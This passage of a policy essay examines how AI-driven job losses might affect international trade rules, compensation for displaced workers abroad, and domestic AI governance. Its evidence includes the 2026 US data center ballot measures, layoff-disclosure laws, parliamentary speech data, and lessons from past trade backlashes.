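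India therefore faces fewer legal obstacles than before to imposing duties on American AI agents, although its trade commitments on services still apply. But it has a good reason not to impose them, because other countries could respond with duties on Indian software services.

Chen's safeguard has little chance of being adopted for now. WTO members normally decide by consensus, so the countries that sell AI would have to accept restrictions on their own exports. Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026) found no real progress in any WTO negotiations by October, because governments were preoccupied with wars, energy prices and constantly changing tariffs.

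### Who would compensate workers in another country?

The American retailer in the Manila example saves $3 million a year and the Philippines loses $4 million. If the former support staff find other work worth more than $1 million a year in total, the two countries together are better off. It would then make more sense for the United States to pay part of the savings to the Philippines than to stop the retailer. But the United States gains whatever the Philippines does, so the two countries are not in a prisoner's dilemma and the United States has no economic reason to offer anything.

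Chen suggests an AI Adjustment Fund at the WTO to help poorer countries pay for training and social safety nets. It would be modeled on the fund attached to the WTO's agreement on fishing subsidies, which relies on voluntary contributions. In 2020, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a different source of money, a windfall clause under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any future profits that reached a sizable share of the world economy's output. The clause would provide no money in a case like Manila's unless some company became extraordinarily profitable.

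The IMF and the World Bank already lend to countries in trouble. An IMF loan could help the Philippines if the peso fell suddenly, and from 1963 to 2009 the IMF had a lending facility for countries whose export earnings had temporarily dropped. But call center exports lost to AI may never come back, and the country would still have to repay the loan. The World Bank can lend for longer and pay for training or better internet access, but its support for middle-income countries such as the Philippines is also mostly loans. The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026) reports that Georgieva used that phrase to describe AI at the two institutions' October meetings, and warned that AI could tilt the economy from labor toward capital.

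Statements by AI summits, the G20 group of large economies and the UN General Assembly do not oblige any government to pay for jobs lost in another country. The declaration from the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi relies on voluntary cooperation, including on retraining. The G20's leaders have not yet issued their 2026 declaration, as they are due to meet in mid-December.

Countries that lose service work may have one source of bargaining power. The United States wants duty-free digital trade until at least the end of 2030, and it needs the consent of the countries that buy its AI. In return, those countries could ask for contributions to an adjustment fund. India and the Philippines would take a risk by asking, because their own service exports would also suffer if the talks failed and duties spread.

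## Would a backlash over jobs strengthen or weaken AI governance?

A backlash over jobs would probably lead countries to pass more rules on AI at home, but few of those rules would make AI safer, and international agreements would become harder to reach and keep. A backlash is a political turn against the people, parties or rules that voters blame for an economic loss. AI governance is the laws, standards, treaties and company commitments that steer how people build and use AI.

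A safety rule might require companies to test new models before release to see whether they can help hackers. That rule would not protect a payroll clerk's job, because a model that passes the test can still do payroll. A tax on automated payroll might save the job for a while, but hackers could misuse the model as easily as before. Some rules, such as a limit on the computing power companies use to train AI, would serve both purposes. Anger about jobs will therefore strengthen safety rules only if politicians connect job losses to AI safety.

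### How could lost jobs lead to safety rules?

Voters rarely notice the accidents that a safety rule prevents, while AI companies know what the rule costs them. Lost jobs would give many more people a reason to want limits on AI, and politicians could add safety rules to the bills those people support.

US Senator Bernie Sanders has combined concern about jobs with demands for AI safety. In October 2025 a report from his office warned that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million US jobs (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law that expressly ends the ban (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*). That law would have to ensure that AI is safe, that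 workers share the gains, and that data centers do not raise electricity prices or harm communities (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Voters who back the bill only because they want lower electricity bills would therefore also be supporting a safety law.

Sanders has since gone further by writing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar. It would pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On 2 December he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency, although only the president can formally declare one. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reports that he planned to cite both voters' worries about jobs and warnings of human extinction from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and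 Yoshua Bengio. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to jobs. Sanders may have supported a ban because researchers alarmed him, and he might have done so even if no American had lost work to AI. His bill has been stuck in committee since September. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and he plans to reintroduce it in January. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any new AI law would have to survive the veto of a president who favors light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so it would need many Republican votes.

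### Do politicians respond to worries about jobs by restricting AI?

So far, most politicians who talk about AI and work want more AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used keywords to find speeches that might be about AI, then had a language model select those that linked AI to work and classify what each speaker proposed. The model agreed with a human coder 97.8 percent of the time on whether a speech was relevant, and did somewhat less well at classifying the proposals.

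| Proposed response | Share of all responses mentioned | Most common topic within it |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI and support for adopting it | 55.2 percent | Economic growth and national investment |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8 percent | Copyright and protection of creative work and media |
| Training | 20.6 percent | Retraining employees |
| Compensation | 2.3 percent | Income support |

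Even the 21.8 percent figure overstates demand for protecting jobs. Only about 27 percent of the regulation proposals, or roughly 6 percent of all proposed responses, concerned safeguards against displacement. A larger share of the regulation proposals concerned copyright.

The parties disagree mostly about whether AI threatens workers. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to work. About 80 to 86 percent of those from conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity, and these parties mostly proposed investment. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often, but also leaned toward investment. Greens were split between investment and regulation.

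The radical right's position matters most for the prediction that job losses will lead to restrictions on AI. Europeans whose work robots could do were more likely to vote for radical-right parties, but these parties talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind rather than campaigning against AI. If office workers who lose their jobs turn to the radical right, they may strengthen parties that offer them tariffs or limits on immigration but want companies to adopt AI faster.

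Parties in government also support AI adoption more than parties in opposition do, even after Chueri and Törnberg adjust for country, year and type of party. They cannot tell whether holding office changes a party's position, but a party that promises to restrict AI may well soften its position once it has to answer for economic growth.

These speeches cannot show whether the prediction is right, because AI had displaced few workers by April 2026. Only 5,317 of the speeches, about one in 285, linked AI to work. Chueri and Törnberg also did not study which laws passed. They expect that visible job losses could increase demands for compensation, make the left more critical or give the radical right a new cause. Still, a backlash would have to move most governments a long way before they restricted AI.

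In the United States, the parties may respond differently to a backlash over jobs. Before the 2026 midterm elections, Leicht argued in *AI & Jobs* that attacking AI over jobs suits Democrats, who already criticize large companies and whose young, urban, office-working voters are more exposed to the losses. Republicans had allied themselves with technology companies and were in power while AI spread. They could point to construction jobs at data centers and treat the losses as a problem for people who mostly vote for the other party. Leicht concluded that it is a mistake to count on job losses to create broad support for strong AI regulation.

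### What did the American backlash of 2026 produce?

American voters did turn against AI in November 2026, but mainly against its data centers. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 local measures to restrict data centers in 10 states. Giella, however, reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures, and Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts 13 states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

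Opponents of data centers complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds land use and local control. Since jobs were not among the main complaints, the votes are weak evidence of how people would react to losing work. They show, however, that local anger can defeat a rich industry. Ruddock reports that political groups funded by AI investors and executives spent millions on the midterms and achieved little.

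A town that bans data centers doesn't slow AI much if companies can build in the next county. A statewide pause would matter more, and the incoming governors of Texas, Georgia and Maine have all called for one. But even a national pause would make AI safer only if it limited the leading companies' computing power, and they could still build abroad.

Worries about jobs have had a more direct effect on laws about layoff notices and reports to the government, but these laws don't restrict what AI may do.

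| Measure | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff notices | Employers state whether AI contributed to a layoff | In use since 2025 |
| Connecticut's AI act | Layoff notices must cover links to AI | In force since October 2026 |
| California's SB 951 | Employers disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff | Signed in September 2026, in force from July 2027 |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Employers report how AI affects their workforce | Passed by the legislature, unsigned in late August 2026 |
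| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Large companies and federal agencies report AI-related job losses every quarter | Introduced in Congress |
| Workforce Transparency Act | Companies may share data on how they use AI at work | Introduced in Congress |

New York's experience suggests that the notices may reveal little. No employer cited AI in a layoff notice in the year after the state began asking, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Over roughly the same period, employers attributed 142,393 announced job cuts across the United States to AI, according to the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Some of those cuts had other causes, and many were outside New York, but zero is still surprisingly low. An employment lawyer told Giella that employers lack clear guidance on what counts as an AI layoff. California's law does not change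 the existing penalties or the rules on which employers must give notice, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026).

New York's AI Labor Information Act would require annual reports from businesses with more than 50 employees, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August, supporters were still asking the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Annual reports could be more useful than layoff notices because they would also cover hiring.

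At the federal level, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner introduced the mandatory reporting bill in November 2025. Warner and Republican Ted Budd followed with the voluntary one in April 2026. According to *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the voluntary bill. It would give researchers anonymous data on which tasks people use AI for and where, but firms that replace many workers could decline to take part.

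Anger about bills and jobs may also have taken attention away from safety. In late September 2026, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats had been demanding AI safeguards before the recess. However, this Congress might have passed no safety law even if electricity had been cheap.

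Companies could also use the backlash to argue for weaker rules. As state and local laws multiply, companies have more to gain from a single federal law that replaces them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal of this kind. A safety group criticized the proposal for doing too little about advanced AI. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but expects the patchwork of state laws to remain.

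### What happened when voters turned against trade agreements?

In 1982 the political scientist John Ruggie called the postwar bargain between open trade and the welfare state "embedded liberalism". Governments lowered tariffs but remained free to maintain employment, support people who lost work and temporarily limit imports that hurt an industry. Ruggie's argument implies that agreements to open markets lose support when governments stop protecting the people they harm.

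American politics since the 1990s fits this argument fairly well. The House of Representatives approved the North American Free Trade Agreement by 234 votes to 200 in 1993, and a similar agreement with Central America by only 217 to 215 in 2005. In 2016 both major presidential candidates opposed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States had just signed with 11 other countries, and President Donald Trump withdrew from it in January 2017. His government also blocked new judges for the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. Import competition was only part of the reason. American governments of both parties had long complained that the WTO's judges exceeded their powers, and support for trade agreements had also become a partisan issue.

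A backlash over jobs would threaten AI safety rules most if governments put them in the same agreement as market access, because voters who wanted to end market access would end the safety rules too. A furniture worker in Hickory, North Carolina, could blame a trade agreement for the imports that closed the factory. A clerk who loses a job to an AI agent might well blame an agreement that keeps the country open to foreign AI services. The clerk has no such reason to blame a treaty on testing dangerous models, which would, if anything, slow AI down.

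Elections also make any commitment less reliable. Suppose each national election has a one in four chance of bringing in a government that leaves an AI agreement. The chance that a country is still a member after three elections is then 0.75³, or about 42 percent. A company or foreign government that expects the rules to disappear has less reason to spend money complying.

The other 11 countries in the Trans-Pacific Partnership went ahead without the United States, and their version took effect in 2018. An AI safety agreement would lose much more if the United States left, since many of the companies it would need to cover are American.

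### Does compensation reduce the backlash?

If Ruggie was right, voters should be more willing to accept disruption when the government compensates people who lose from it. The evidence is mixed, but it suggests that cutting this support makes a backlash worse.

Foster and Frieden, in *Compensation, Austerity, and Populism*, compared 189 elections in 17 western European countries between 1990 and 2017. Populist parties did worse where governments spent more on income support for unemployed people. In survey data, a 25 percent increase in spending on labor market programs was associated with a fall from 13 to 7 percent in the chance of voting for a populist party. A 20 percent cut was associated with an increase of six percentage points, with a larger increase among people who had been unemployed for at least three months.

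An effect this large is hard to believe. Foster and Frieden warn that they cannot make strong causal claims, because countries with generous benefits differ from others in many ways. The figures also come from a draft, and the published version, *Compensation, austerity and populism* (2026), uses a different set of 134 elections in 16 countries between 1990 and 2021.

Other researchers have found small or opposite effects. Foster and Frieden cite Jane Gingrich's conclusion that compensating workers who face automation has weak or inconsistent effects and may strengthen the far right. *Cushion or Catalyst* (Köppl-Turyna and Ennser-Jedenastik, 2018) found that a stronger welfare state can raise the vote for the populist radical right and make immigration matter more to voters. This may be because people with generous benefits worry more about sharing them with newcomers.

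The findings on spending cuts are more consistent. Baccini and Sattler (2020) found that austerity increased support for economically nationalist parties. Foster and Frieden cite studies linking cuts to support for Brexit in Britain and for the Sweden Democrats, a radical-right party. AI-driven job losses could provoke a similar backlash, because lost wages would also reduce tax revenue, and governments might have to cut benefits just as more people needed them.

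The US Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to pay for training and income support for workers who lost jobs to imports. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that job losses from foreign competition reduced the vote for the president's party more than other job losses did, but that between 2000 and 2004 this effect was smaller where the government had approved more of the affected workers for help. But the program never reached most people hurt by Chinese imports, and it had few dependable supporters. In 2015 House Democrats, most of whom supported the program, voted down its renewal to block a linked bill that would help the president conclude the Trans-Pacific Partnership. Congress renewed the program weeks later, but let its authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in 2022.

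A similar program for AI would have to decide which layoffs AI caused, which would probably be hard, judging by New York's empty notices. Supporting anyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, avoids this problem. Senator Ron Wyden proposed one such bill in October 2026, which would double the length of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Many of the other bills in Congress focus on training.

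Politicians may be choosing the less effective tool against a backlash. In the parliamentary speeches, they proposed training about nine times as often as compensation. Yet surveys cited by Foster and Frieden suggest that populist voters, more than any other group, favor higher cash benefits and are the least supportive of spending on education and job programs. Training may still be the better policy for a young worker, but a 58-year-old clerk who loses a job is more likely to want an income until retirement.

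### Would countries that lose work accept rules written by AI suppliers?

Under Ruggie's bargain, governments compensated their own workers, and no foreign government compensates support staff in Manila for work they lose to AI. If the United States drafted global rules on AI, it would be asking the Philippines to sign them after American companies had taken over part of an important Philippine export industry.

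Whether it would sign depends on what the rules required:

| Possible rule | Cost to the Philippines | Would its refusal make AI less safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers test powerful models before release | Almost none | Hardly, while the developers are elsewhere |
| Governments inspect large data centers | Small | Yes, if companies built data centers there to avoid inspection |
| Members admit any AI agent that the supplier's government has approved | High, because the country could no longer restrict foreign agents | Not much |

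The Philippines has good reasons to want the tests and inspections, because hackers with a dangerous model could attack Manila's banks as easily as New York's. It has much less reason to accept the last rule. Suppliers might insist on that rule anyway, since they want open markets as well as safety, and a Philippine government that agreed to it soon after mass layoffs could lose votes at the next election.

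Poorer countries have before now accepted rules written largely by rich ones. When the WTO began in 1995, its members had to protect foreign patents and copyrights, which mostly benefited companies in rich countries. Developing countries agreed partly because the same package promised to phase out limits on their textile exports. Many later felt they had made a bad deal, above all on the price of medicines. Access to foreign markets would be less persuasive to a country losing its service exports to AI, because its clients no longer need what it sells.

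The 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is a more hopeful precedent. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that did not join, but China and India held out until rich countries agreed in 1990 to pay for switching to substitutes. Both joined within about two years. An AI agreement could likewise pay countries that lose work and limit sales of advanced chips to countries that refuse inspections.

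The American data center bill would ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without equivalent safety and environmental laws, and the sponsor's summary mentions no money to help them comply. The Philippines could pass such laws to keep buying American equipment, pass them but enforce them weakly, or turn to Chinese suppliers. Buyers can also refuse such demands, as Brazil and Turkey did over digital customs duties.

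A backlash in the supplying countries would make agreement harder still, because a rule that protects jobs can look like a safety rule. If Congress required a person in the United States to supervise every AI agent that handles American customers, supporters could call this human oversight, but it would also take supervising jobs away from workers in Manila who could do them just as well. Trade negotiators dealt with a similar problem in food by requiring WTO members, since 1995, to base their food safety rules on scientific evidence, so that a government cannot ban foreign beef merely to protect its own farmers. An AI agreement could require similar evidence that a rule reduces a risk, but the United States and the Philippines would both have to trust the judges.
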